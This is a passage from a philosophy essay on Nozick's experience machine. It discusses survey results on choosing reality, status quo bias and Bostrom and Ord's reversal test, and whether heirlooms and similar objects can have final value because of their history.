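| Other people need her | They can plug in too | In Lin's version, nobody depends on the person in the machine |
| Plugging in is frightening | Readers must ignore brief distress | Nobody decides to plug in |
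| She already lives in reality | Not dealt with | Neither person changes from one life to the other |
| Reality costs nothing extra | The machine offers more pleasure | Not dealt with |

The new version removes a good deal, including B, which was still present in Nozick's offer. But the reader is now judging which of two strangers had the better life, rather than revealing what she would keep or give up, and she may be using the wrong standard. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that readers favor the real novelist because her life does more for the world, which makes it morally better but not better for her. Silverstein has a similar worry about beauty and human excellence. Bramble thinks the change weakens the argument for a different reason. He finds it much more natural to call two lives equal when they feel identical than to say that someone halfway through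 a real life would do best to plug in.

The last row of the table is the most serious difficulty, and Weijers and Nicholls call it the freebie problem. When two lives feel the same and one of them is also real, the reality is free. Anyone who is less than completely certain of hedonism should take it, just to be safe. They score the real life 7 out of 10 for experience and 9 for reality, and the machine life 7 and 1. Suppose that someone is 95 percent sure that hedonism is true, and thinks that if it is false, a point of reality is worth as much as a point of experience. Then

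real life = 7 + 0.05 × 9 = 7.45

machine life = 7 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.05

She should choose the real life, although she is almost a hedonist. A person who loves reality would choose it too, so we can't tell them apart by this choice. If the machine's experience score rises from 7 to 8, the machine life comes to 8.05 and she should switch to it, while the other person may well still choose the real life.

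Lin could reply that the original question was which life is better for the person living it, and that hedging affects what it is wise to choose more than what it is reasonable to believe. Someone who is 95 percent sure of hedonism can choose the real life and still say that the two are probably equal. Weijers and Nicholls hold that choosing, preferring and intuitively ranking are equivalent in most cases. This seems unjustified when people are free to answer "equal", but it is more plausible when they aren't. A 2017 survey by the philosopher Rowland asked which of two equally happy lives a stranger should choose and gave no option for a tie, so a hedonist with even the slightest doubt had a reason to pick the real one.

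Weijers and Nicholls propose a scenario that restores the trade-off between pleasure and reality but is still about strangers. One person spends a whole life on a perfectly working machine and has very positive experiences overall, while another spends a whole life in reality and has only slightly positive ones. Both lives are very different from the reader's own, to reduce bias toward the familiar. Readers rate how good each life was for the person living it, from 1 to 10, and may give both the same score. Weijers and Nicholls say it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favor the machine life. By that standard, even an equal split would count against hedonism.

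## The view that refusal mostly reflects status quo bias

Anyone who turns down the experience machine also turns down an enormous change to her life. Perhaps she refuses mostly because of that change, and would be just as reluctant to leave a simulated life if she already had one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) counts such reluctance as status quo bias only if it is inappropriate.

In a classic experiment, researchers rewarded students for filling out a short questionnaire, giving mugs to one group and chocolate bars to the other. They then invited everyone to swap by raising a card marked "Trade". The rewards were assigned at random, so about half of the students should have received the one they liked less, but about 90 percent kept what they had.

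Bostrom and Ord do not treat this as proof of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which is not irrational. They think attachment is a less likely explanation for the results of a study in which people imagined inheriting money and choosing how to invest it. An investment became much more popular when the question said that a significant part of the money was already in it, although switching would cost next to nothing. The participants owned none of the investments and were only imagining a starting point, as readers of a thought experiment do.

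Part of the explanation seems to be loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, says that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose a woman thinks that contact with reality is worth 10 units to her and that the machine's extra pleasure is worth 15. If she weighed gains and losses equally, she would plug in. If she counts losses double, plugging in means gaining 15 and losing 20, so she refuses. Now suppose she has been on the machine all her life. Leaving would mean gaining 10 and losing 30, so she refuses that as well. She will stay where she is unless the new option is more than twice as good as the old one, so the small benefit that a tester adds to break a tie won't change her choice.

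The woman in this example does value reality for its own sake, but loss aversion makes her seem to value it more than she does. A person who cared only about pleasure might also refuse, if she focused on losing the familiar pleasures of her present life. So a tester who knows only that someone refused can't tell whether loss aversion exaggerated how much that person values reality for its own sake or produced the refusal without any such value.

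### Starting on the machine

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Kolber reversed Nozick's question in 1994 by asking whether people already connected to an experience machine would get off. The choice is still between pleasure and reality, so anyone who refuses Nozick's offer because she values reality should be willing to leave. Kolber argued that many people would stay. If he was right, Nozick's conclusion depends on asking people who believe they are not connected, and Nozick would need a reason to trust their answers over those of people who start on the machine.

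Kolber made his argument without collecting data. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put a similar question to undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, reprints the story they read. A man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to the door on a Saturday morning and says that neurophysiologists have connected the student's brain to an experience machine by mistake. The student's whole life so far, he explains, has come from a computer program designed to provide pleasure, and even the unpleasant parts were meant to lead to something better. The student can return to real life or stay connected. If the student stays, the machine's operators will erase the memory of the conversation.

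De Brigard wrote three versions of the ending. In one, the man says nothing about what real life is like. In another, he says that the student is really a prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia. In the third, the student is really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. Each version went to 24 students (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). De Brigard then ran a second neutral version, which added only that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far."

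| What students heard about real life | Chose reality | Stayed on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are rich artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is not at all like their present life | 41% | 59% |

The prison result is the most lopsided but says the least about bias. Most people would rather avoid prison whatever they think about reality, and Nozick had asked readers not to compare the machine with a life of torture. (The Internet Encyclopedia gives 13 percent as the result of the reversed question, without mentioning the prison.)

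The Monaco result is more surprising. The artist's life is real and sounds delightful, so a student who cared about reality, pleasure or both would seem to have good reason to go, yet half of the students stayed. A hedonist could defend staying, since the visitor has just said that the machine exists to provide pleasure and that past troubles were leading to more pleasure. But it seems unlikely that half of the students reasoned this way. A simpler explanation is that they didn't want to give up the lives they knew.

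De Brigard concludes that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether virtual or real. This aversion would also lead people to refuse Nozick's offer, so he thinks it is wrong to treat their refusal as evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

De Brigard (2025) restates the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding that risk aversion may also influence refusals and that users of Second Life, an online virtual world, find meaning and fulfillment there. The argument doesn't fully support the title. If status quo bias explains the refusals, that removes one reason to believe that people value reality without giving us a reason to believe that they don't. Second Life doesn't settle the question either, because its users meet other real people there and can log off whenever they like, which makes it more like Crisp's shared virtual world than Nozick's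 tank.

De Brigard's own results are also evidence that status quo bias was not the only influence. The students were leaving the same life in the prison and Monaco versions, so attachment to that life can't explain why 12 of them would leave for Monaco and only 3 for prison. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suggests that many people believe reality is good for them in itself but that pleasure matters more. Someone with this view would refuse a real life in prison and might well accept one in Monaco. She would make the same choice as a hedonist in the prison version, although she is not one.

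### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord developed a general method for detecting status quo bias, and illustrated it with the debate over human enhancement. Suppose that scientists find a safe and affordable way to raise everyone's intelligence. Some people object that the long-term results would be bad, perhaps because smarter people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. The reversal test examines such an objection in three steps:

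1. Ask the objectors whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence a little by some equally safe method.
2. If they say no, point out that they now believe a small change in either direction would make things worse, so the present level must be at least a local optimum.
3. Ask them why. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test depends on the fact that human intelligence is unlikely to be at a local optimum by chance. It could have settled at any of a wide range of levels, and only a few of them can be local optima, so anyone who believes that humanity is at one of them owes an explanation.

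Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the status quo. Evolution has probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body, so both larger and smaller hearts would be worse. A change can also be too disruptive to be worth making, as switching to the metric system might be for the United States. Or the possible losses from a change might outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord consider these reasons for leaving human intelligence as it is and reject them. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction in a very different environment, and its results needn't be best for people now. But they think it is reasonable to leave height alone, because making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and people would have to redesign clothes, buildings and vehicles.

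Their double reversal test handles switching costs and risk better. It uses a longer story, to which we can add numbers. Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale.

1. A poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage and lower the average to 90. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 10 points. Should people take it? Surely they should, and the average stays at 100.
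2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. As people's brains recover, the average will rise to 110, because the therapy is permanent. Should people put new poison in the water to keep the average at 100? That would be absurd.
3. But a population with an average of 110 and clean water is just what the therapy would have produced if there had never been any poison. Someone who welcomes that result at the end of the story has a strong reason to welcome it at the beginning.

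The story works because "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. People preserve the first by taking the therapy, and the second by later leaving the water alone. In the second step, a person whose real attachment is to the status quo cannot preserve both, so she has to think about which outcome is better. Her answer should already take into account the risks and the difficulty of adjusting to higher intelligence. It may leave out moral differences between acting and allowing something to happen, which Bostrom and Ord set aside because they are concerned only with consequences.

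### From a sliding scale to a substitute

The reversal test applies to quantities that can go up or down, and a choice between an original and a substitute involves no such quantity. When Alice is offered a capsule in place of vegetables, for example, there is no opposite change to ask her about.

Weijers adapts the test by changing which option the person already has. In his story, a philosopher goes to a conference on the experience machine and learns that she has been on one all along. She takes a pill to wake up and finds reality much like the world she knew, but a little duller. Most of her friends and family are either on machines or don't exist, and the man she knows as Dad is not her father. Another pill would return her to the machine and erase her memory of leaving. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's. He treats the story as an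 instance of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test and concludes that status quo bias best explains both sets of answers.

Weijers's version is similar to the reversal test but lacks its argument from coincidence. Intelligence has very many possible levels, so it would be surprising if the present one were best, but when there are only two options, it isn't surprising if the one a person already has is better. Weijers's version relies on inconsistency instead. If people prefer reality when they start in reality, and the machine when they start on the machine, then at least some of them are responding to the starting point. In this respect, it is more like the double reversal test, which also changes what counts as the status quo.

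A tester could use something like the double reversal test on the climber who refused the cable car. Suppose that a rockfall closes her route for two years, and she rides to the summit instead. By the time the route reopens, she is used to the cable car. If she goes back to climbing anyway, love of the climb explains her choice better than habit does. If she keeps riding, her first refusal may have been largely habit, though she may also have discovered that she likes the ride. The test could still mislead, because she may have thought of herself as a climber throughout those two years, in which case climbing remained her status quo.

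Bostrom and Ord also have a different purpose from a tester's. They want to know whether a change would have good consequences overall, and they say that someone judging this has to do more than report her own likings. A substitution test is meant to find out what a person cares about. If a student has become fond of her mug, her fondness is part of the answer, and a tester who dismissed it as bias could discard something the student cares about. Whether it can be rational to prefer what one already has is a separate dispute, but a tester can't show that a refusal was a mistake just by showing that it depended on the starting point.

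### How well the evidence holds up

De Brigard's percentages are very rough because each version had only 24 students. The 13 percent who chose prison were 3 people. The 50 percent who chose Monaco were 12, and by standard statistical methods, the true figure could be from about 31 to 69 percent. The Monaco version and the first neutral one differ by a single student, which is too little evidence to conclude that wealth made reality less attractive.

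De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's original question, as Weijers (2013) points out in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*. The best available comparison is with Weijers's own students. Of those 79 students, 66 (84 percent) chose reality over Nozick's machine, compared with 54 percent in De Brigard's first neutral version. The 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even with samples this small. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and nobody knows how much of the gap any such differences explain.

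The philosopher Basil Smith criticized De Brigard's study for its small samples and lack of detail about its methods. But when Smith gave a similar story to a more varied group of people in two countries, 71 percent chose to stay on the machine. So at least the willingness to stay does not seem to be limited to a few American undergraduates.

Rowland and Weijers both object that the reversed question still has status quo bias, which now favors the machine. They are right, so De Brigard's figures are no better than Nozick's as a measure of how much people value reality. However, two measurements with opposite biases can be more useful than one. If status quo bias is about equally strong in both directions, the unbiased figure should be roughly midway between them. The midpoint of 84 and 54 percent is 69 percent, and using the second neutral version instead gives about 62 percent. These are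 crude estimates from different groups of people, but on either one, a majority would still choose reality.

The reversal changes more than the starting point, contrary to what that estimate assumes. A student who has spent her whole life on the machine has little reason to fear that it will break down. Leaving may also mean losing everyone she knows, which Smith thinks explains much of the result. In the terms used earlier, the reversal changes D (doubt that the substitute works) and O (the other ends that the original serves) as well as B (the pull of the present option).

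Weijers replies that these differences all concern what people already have and know, so they count as status quo bias too. This is convincing for the fear of a breakdown, which is a mistake because the story rules one out. It is less convincing for friends and family. Weijers accepts that it might be rational to stay for the sake of relationships on the machine, but says this would be good news for hedonists because it would show that reality is not what matters. It would be only partly good news, because a person who turned down greater happiness in Monaco to stay with her friends would be giving up pleasure for *them*, even if they were simulated.

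In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, that they overlook one way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize. Bostrom and Ord themselves acknowledge in a footnote that the test tends to give a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Entering the experience machine means exchanging one's whole life for another, which is about as large as a change can be. So even if the test succeeds against opponents of a small rise in intelligence, it does little to discredit people who refuse the machine, and the case against them has to rest on the inconsistency between surveys.

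### What people should do when the options trade places

If status quo bias explained all of the refusals, people would cling to whichever option they were told they already had. As many would stay on the machine in De Brigard's story as stay in reality in Nozick's. If valuing reality explained all of them, people would choose reality equally often from either starting point. Taking Weijers's 84 percent as the baseline gives these predictions:

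| | Choose reality when they start in reality | Choose reality when they start on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only status quo bias matters | 84% | 16% |
| Only the value of reality matters | 84% | 84% |
| Observed, neutral versions | 84% | 54% and 41% |

The observed figures fall between the two predictions. The starting point evidently makes a large difference, but people were much less reluctant to leave the machine than to leave reality. That difference is hard to explain by status quo bias alone.

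A better experiment would randomly assign similar people to one starting point or the other and keep everything else the same, including how pleasant each life is and who is in it. If De Brigard is right, most people in each group should keep what they have. The same should hold for more ordinary substitutes. If Alice refuses the capsule only because vegetables are what she always eats, an Alice who grew up on capsules should refuse the vegetables.

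## The view that some things are valued for their own sake because of their history

Suppose a jeweler cleans a woman's ring, which once belonged to her grandmother, but sends back a perfect copy by mistake and doesn't notice for two years. When he calls to apologize, she will probably want the old ring back. Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, can't explain this, because by then she is used to the copy. A number of philosophers would say that she values the old ring for its own sake because of its history. If they are right, a person can turn down a perfect substitute for a reason that has nothing to do with habit or with anything the original does for her.

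### Isolating a thing and replacing it

G. E. Moore's theory of value leaves no room for such a reason. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, and that anything exactly like it must therefore have the same value to the same degree. The copy is exactly like the ring, so it must be exactly as good. (Internal properties, as the philosophers Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) use the term in *A Distinction in Value*, include a thing's relations to its own parts. A car's having four seats is internal to it, but its having belonged to a film star is not.)

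Moore's isolation test, which asks whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely alone, fits this theory. A thing alone in the universe keeps its shape and material but has no owner. If it is still good, its goodness presumably rests on its internal properties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Moore used the test against hedonism. He thought it absurd that a world containing only pleasure could be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty.

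Isolating a thing and replacing it change different things:

| Procedure | Internal properties | Further results | History and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the thing | Same | Gone | Gone |
| Offer a functional substitute | Usually different | Same | Different |
| Offer a perfect duplicate | Same | Same | Different |

Moore's test considers the ring in isolation, which removes its connection to the grandmother along with everything the ring does. By that test, the ring is worth no more than any other gold band just like it. A perfect duplicate is more useful to a tester because it differs from the ring in its history and in almost nothing else, though it may give less comfort to a woman who knows she is wearing a copy.

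### Two distinctions where Moore saw one

The usual reply to Moore starts from Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), which separates what is good as an end from what is good in itself. This allows for extrinsic final value, meaning that people can value a thing for its own sake even though its value comes from outside it.

She supports this with what amounts to a substitution test. People who want mink coats, she says, would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas kept the cold out better. So warmth can't be all they want. But nobody would ever have thought about coats if humans didn't feel the cold, and Korsgaard finds it absurd to call a mink coat unconditionally valuable. She concludes that people can value such a coat partly for its own sake, on condition that it is useful. (A tester would want to rule out showing off before agreeing, since a parka is no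 good for that.)

The owner of a mink coat would presumably accept another one just like it, but some objects are prized for their particular past, which a perfect duplicate would lack. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation served its purpose long ago, yet Kagan suggested in 1998 that destroying it would still make the world poorer. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, a hat of Napoleon's and a gun from the battle of Verdun. The philosopher Guy Fletcher makes a similar case for family heirlooms. As Tenen (2022) reports in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Fletcher thinks it reasonable to refuse to exchange an heirloom even for something that would bring as much pleasure, comfort and happy remembrance.

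Rarity is also a relation, but it differs from history. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley pointed out that the Post Office could destroy a rare stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more, without touching the stamp itself. He took this to show that nobody can value the stamp for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this assumes what he needed to prove, that value for its own sake must depend on what a thing is like in itself. A tester could separate rarity from history by burning the original stamp as she hands over the copy. There are then as many such stamps as before, so the collector loses something only if she cares about more than rarity, such as the stamp having come from the first printing.

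Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think these examples make a better case than Korsgaard's own argument, which relies on the idea that a thing's value can have its "source" outside the thing. "Source" could mean the features that people value the thing for, or it could mean whatever makes those features count. In chess, a move is legal because of the position on the board, but only human conventions make any position matter. Similarly, if a man loves a song purely for its melody, his love may give the song its value, but he loves it for something internal to the song, so any recording with the same melody will please him. Even if all value comes from human desires, then, a tester still has to find out what a person desires the thing *for*, because a perfect copy will satisfy someone who desires it for its shape but not someone who desires it for its past.

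### Whether the thing is only a link

One objection is that Diana's admirers want her dress only as a means of feeling connected to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish for connection may help explain how the admirers came to value the dress. But they deny that the admirers must value it for that connection, because people who idolize Diana do not simply find her dress useful. They compare the dress with a wilderness untouched by humans, which people may go on valuing even if they can never visit it.

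The wilderness is the more convincing example because nobody has any contact with it, but a tester could put the dress in the same position. Suppose the dress lies in a vault that nobody will ever open, and an admirer can pay a modest sum to save it from a fire. If she pays, although she will never see, touch or own it, then feeling close to Diana through the dress can't be her whole reason. If she sees no point in paying, the objection was probably right about her. Different admirers may well give different answers.

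Even someone who pays may care most about something larger than the object. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) accepts that people value mementos for the connection they give, and value that connection in its own right. It treats as a separate question whether people ultimately care about the memento or about some larger thing to which it adds value. For example, a widow would refuse copies of her husband's letters whether she cared about each letter for its own sake or cared about the marriage and regarded the letters as what is left of it.

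### Things and states of affairs

When people say that a wilderness is valuable because no human has touched it, Moore's defenders reply that the value really belongs to a state of affairs, namely that an untouched wilderness exists. The lack of human contact is a relation between the wilderness and something outside it, but it is internal to the state of affairs, so the value still rests on internal properties. Kagan himself seems to have thought that this reply might work.

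Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that it puts "the cart before the horse." If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also ask which state of affairs is good in the case of the dress. It might be good that the dress exists, or only that it goes on existing now that it is here, which is closer to the reasons that the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jacob Nebel give for keeping what exists. Or perhaps its existence is not good, and it would only be bad if someone destroyed the dress on purpose. People can treasure the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested that the good state of affairs is that the dress belonged to Diana. But it would be strange to think it good that she owned the dress, rather than to think the dress precious because she did.

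One reason for wanting to reduce all final value to the value of states of affairs is to avoid counting the same value more than once, which Perrine (2023) shows is easy to do in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*. Suppose a situation has three components, A, B and C, and only A has any value, say 10 units. Someone who adds up the value of every smaller part will count 10 for A alone, 10 for A with B, and 10 for A with C, for a total of 30. Counting both the dress and the fact that the dress exists looks like the same mistake. Perrine finds it plausible that individual objects can have final value, but thinks they get it from their connection to states of affairs that have it.

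To avoid double counting, we should not add both values together, but this doesn't settle which of the two to leave out. Someone who finds the dress's value more basic could count that and leave out the value of the state of affairs.

A more important reason comes from the common view that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to prefer or promote it. Strictly speaking, people prefer and promote states of affairs. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, for example, prefers *having* or *eating* the apple. If being valuable is just being worth preferring or promoting, then only states of affairs can be valuable.

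Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that preferring and promoting are not the only fitting responses to value. People also love, admire, respect, cherish and protect, and they direct these responses at the thing or person itself. It is fitting to protect an untouched wilderness, for example, and to cherish and preserve Diana's dress. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, someone who loves a gravely ill man may wish, out of love, that he die quickly and mercifully. She values him as much as ever, but she does not prefer that he go on existing.

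This seems right as a description of how people value things. A substitution test can't confirm it, though, because all the tester gets to see is a preference. An admirer who cherishes the dress and a philosopher who thinks it good that Diana's dress exists will both turn down a copy. (A reward function also scores states, so whether it can represent the history of a dress depends on what its states include.)

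### Whether such value is really final

Michael Zimmerman, a leading defender of Moore's view, raises a different doubt. A stamp's rarity and its usefulness for communication both depend on its relations to other things. Nobody thinks that helping people communicate makes a stamp valuable for its own sake, so Zimmerman asks why being rare should. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and don't try to settle it, but they point out that the same puzzle arises for internal features. Some internal features make a thing valuable for its own sake and others don't, and telling which do requires a theory of what is actually good.

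Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, argues more directly that the famous examples fail. His argument about the pen runs roughly as follows:

1. If Lincoln's pen has final value, it has it because the pen was useful.
2. The pen's usefulness was valuable only because something else, the end of slavery, was valuable.
3. So any final value the pen has depends on the value of something else.
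4. Final value never depends on the value of something else.
5. So the pen has no final value.

Kagan accepts the first step, since he says the pen would probably have no final value without its role in freeing the slaves. Tucker similarly argues that Diana's dress would not have the value it has if she had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life.

The fourth step is the weak point. Tenen notes that people value an heirloom only if it came from a certain relative, and that their reason for valuing it often derives from how much that relative matters to them. Several philosophers nevertheless hold that people value heirlooms partly for their own sake. A father may treasure his daughter's first drawing because he loves her, without using the drawing for anything. His love explains why the drawing matters to him, but the drawing is not a means to that love. Tucker could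 reserve "final" for value that depends on nothing else, but then someone could value a thing neither finally nor as a means, and a tester would need a third category. Tucker also admits that it is unclear how his argument would apply to a forest that no human has touched.

Tucker puts the pen, the dress and the coat in a third category, *sentimental value*, which is roughly the capacity to stir someone's feelings. This value is relative to a person, whereas he takes final value to be impartial. He accuses Kagan and the others of treating "valued" and "valuable" as synonyms. That complaint is reasonable if the question is whether the world is better for containing Lincoln's pen, but a tester wants to know what a particular person cares about. Even on Tucker's account, sentimental value is not value as a means, so a tester would be wrong to conclude that an heirloom was only a means.

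But his description of sentimental value doesn't quite capture what people care about. If someone secretly replaced an heirloom with a perfect copy, the copy would stir the same feelings in an owner who never found out. Few owners would agree to this in advance, so they must want more than an object that stirs their feelings.

In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker offers another defense of Moore, based on what "final" means. If it means "valuable as an end," then anything with final value must be a goal, something a person can try to bring about. Nobody can bring about Diana's dress. An admirer can aim to own it or see it preserved, but these are states of affairs. So on this meaning only states of affairs have final value, and Tucker argues that their value is always internal to them. If a friendship is good only when it makes the friends happy, for example, he would say that the final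 good is the *happy friendship*, which includes that condition.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already conceded that things are not ends in this sense. They meant only that the dress's value does not lie merely in its leading to something else of value. Tucker therefore considers a second sense of "final," "non-derivative," in which a thing has final value if its value does not come from the value of anything else. He doubts that objects have this kind of value but is willing to grant that they do, and that it might call for love, respect or care rather than promotion. But he thinks it would have little importance for value theory, which is mainly about ranking lives, outcomes and whole worlds, since there is no need to rank objects such as pens or coats.

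He may be right about value theory, but he grants the point that matters to someone about to replace a thing. Someone deciding whether to melt down an heirloom needs to know whether its owner would regard the replacement as a loss, not where the heirloom ranks among the world's goods. Some philosophers have proposed that objects such as frying pans can have value of their own, but not the same kind of value as happiness or knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this compromise to Ben Bradley. A tester could accept it too, as long as she doesn't treat the objects' kind of value as merely instrumental.

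### Irreplaceable means and replaceable ends

Tenen shows that people can value irreplaceable things as means and replaceable things for their own sake. Fletcher's argument about heirlooms relies on something like the assumption that they don't.

In Tenen's example of an irreplaceable means, Candace loses her partner's ring, a gift from the partner's grandmother, while moving house. She wants it back because her partner gets a special joy from holding it and feeling connected to the past, not because she values the ring for its own sake. No other ring will give her partner that connection, so Candace would refuse every substitute, including a perfect copy.

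A person can refuse every substitute for something she values only as a means, if her end is narrow enough. If she wants to hold the very ring her grandmother wore, for example, only that ring can serve her end. The same difficulty arose with Nozick's suggestion that people want to live their lives themselves.

Tenen's remedy is to look at people's reasons. Someone values a thing only for the sake of something else if all her reasons for looking after it come from wanting it to help cause that other thing or be part of it. If some of her reasons are different, she also values it for its own sake. For example, she might protect an heirloom simply because her grandmother made it.

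This is more accurate than watching for refusals, but it may be hard to apply, because people often don't know their own reasons or would rather give a flattering one. Another approach is to keep the ring the same and change the purpose it serves. Suppose Candace's partner loses all interest in the ring. If Candace then stops looking for it, she wanted it for her partner's sake. If she keeps looking, she probably had some other reason as well.

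Pleasure is the clearest example of something that people value for its own sake but can replace. If two pleasures feel exactly alike, someone may be content with either. Tenen gives the example of a listener who values hearing a song on the radio for its own sake but wouldn't mind missing it if the station played it again a few minutes later. Christopher Grau has suggested that even some memorabilia may be like this. A cyclist may want her bicycle for winning races and also admire its sleek, aerodynamic design. Another bicycle of the same model has the same design, so she could accept it as a replacement even if she valued the first one as more than a means.

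A good substitute must therefore bring about the same further results but lack the feature that the tester suspects of having final value. Suppose a man drinks coffee every morning, and the tester wants to know whether he values the pleasure of drinking it or only the lift it gives his mood. Offering him an equally good cup from another café is useless, because he will accept it in either case. It would be better to offer a tasteless pill that lifts his mood just as much. If he turns it down, and the tester has ruled out the usual doubts and dislikes, he probably values the pleasure.

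### One ring and three offers

Suppose that Alice has a gold ring that her grandmother wore every day. A tester offers to exchange it for an identical copy, for another ring that her grandmother also wore, or for a better ring from a shop. The other ring is as handsome as the first but has a different design. Each offer comes with a little money, so that Alice has a reason to accept if she really doesn't mind. Her answers will depend on what she values:

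| What Alice values | Identical copy | Other ring her grandmother wore | Better ring from a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something handsome to wear | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| This particular design | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Being reminded of her grandmother | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Having a ring her grandmother wore | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| This ring, because of its history | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
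| Her mother's joy in seeing her wear this ring | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Refusing the shop's ring reveals the least, although most people would think of that substitute first. Alice would refuse it in five of the six cases, so the tester learns only that she wants more than a handsome ring. Refusing the copy reveals more, because it shows that she cares about something beyond how the ring looks and feels, most likely its history.

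Alice may still have other reasons for refusing. She may be used to her ring, like the students who kept their mugs, or she may expect less comfort from a ring she knows to be a copy. A mix-up like the jeweler's would control for the first reason. To control for the second, the tester could ask whether she would agree to a secret exchange if she would immediately forget agreeing to it. She would then get the same comfort from the copy as she does from her ring now, so if she still refuses, she wants more than the comfort.

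Offering Alice the other ring helps to identify which part of the history matters. But if she accepts it, that can't show whether she values her connection to her grandmother and regards either ring as a way to have it, or values each ring for its own sake and thinks them equally precious.

If Alice refuses the other ring, the tester should ask what it lacks. Perhaps her grandmother was married in Alice's ring, or took it off her own finger and gave it to her. The tester could then offer objects that each have one of these connections but lack another, such as a bracelet from the same wedding or a ring that her grandmother gave her but never wore. The only object with the right history may be the ring Alice already has, in which case no further offer will reveal anything.

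At that point Alice may value the ring itself, or she may be like Candace and keep it for her mother's sake. She refuses all three offers in both cases, so the tester has to ask whether she would take the copy if her mother no longer cared about the ring. If she would, she was keeping the ring for her mother. If she would still refuse, her mother's joy was not her only reason.

All of these answers depend on what Alice believes about the ring. Suppose her grandfather secretly pawned the original years before she was born and bought a copy to replace it. Alice has been wearing the copy all along, and she would refuse to exchange it for another copy. The tester would still be right that she wants the ring her grandmother was married in, although she doesn't have it. Someone who found the original in a pawnshop would be wrong to infer from her years of contentment with the copy that a copy was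 all she wanted.

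## Whether people still choose reality when other differences are removed

Nobody can offer a substitute for a person's life that differs only in not being real. Someone who turns down Nozick's experience machine keeps reality, but she also keeps her friends, her habits and a body that isn't floating in a tank, and she doesn't have to rely on a machine that might break. Several philosophers have therefore rewritten Nozick's story to remove some of these differences, and then counted how many people still choose reality.

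### Choosing for a stranger

In August 2012, Weijers handed out survey sheets to first-year students in two marketing and two philosophy classes. Each sheet had one of seven experience machine stories, and nobody answered more than one. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original story, 16 percent said they would enter the machine, according to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* The marketing and philosophy students did not differ significantly.

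Rowland reprints the story that Weijers considers least biased, which is about a stranger named Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life on an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Readers imagine that they have tried a machine themselves, found it vastly more enjoyable and varied than ordinary life, and never suspected that it wasn't real. They then say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends and assuming that the machines always work.

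This time, 42 of 77 students (54.5 percent) chose the machine. (Rowland reports 82 students, but no whole number out of 82 comes to 54.5 percent.) With a sample this small, the true figure could be between about 43 and 66 percent, so it is safer to call the result an even split than a majority for the machine. Weijers concludes only that his story gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

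Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, divides the rise from Nozick's story to this one into three steps. Reducing irrelevant details, while still asking people about their own lives, added 16 percentage points to the machine's share. Asking about a stranger added 12, and having the stranger start with half his life on the machine added another 12. (These add up to 40, about a point more than the percentages above imply.)

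Only the last step was meant to change the starting point alone, but it also told readers that nearly all of Boris's worst experiences had happened in reality, which is a reason to leave reality whatever one is used to. The middle step is ambiguous too, because a person choosing for a stranger has neither her own habits to protect nor her own husband or house to lose. In a talk the year before, Weijers tentatively put the effect of status quo bias at about 25 points, roughly the sum of the last two steps, but added that most or all of it might come from people wanting to keep their relationships.

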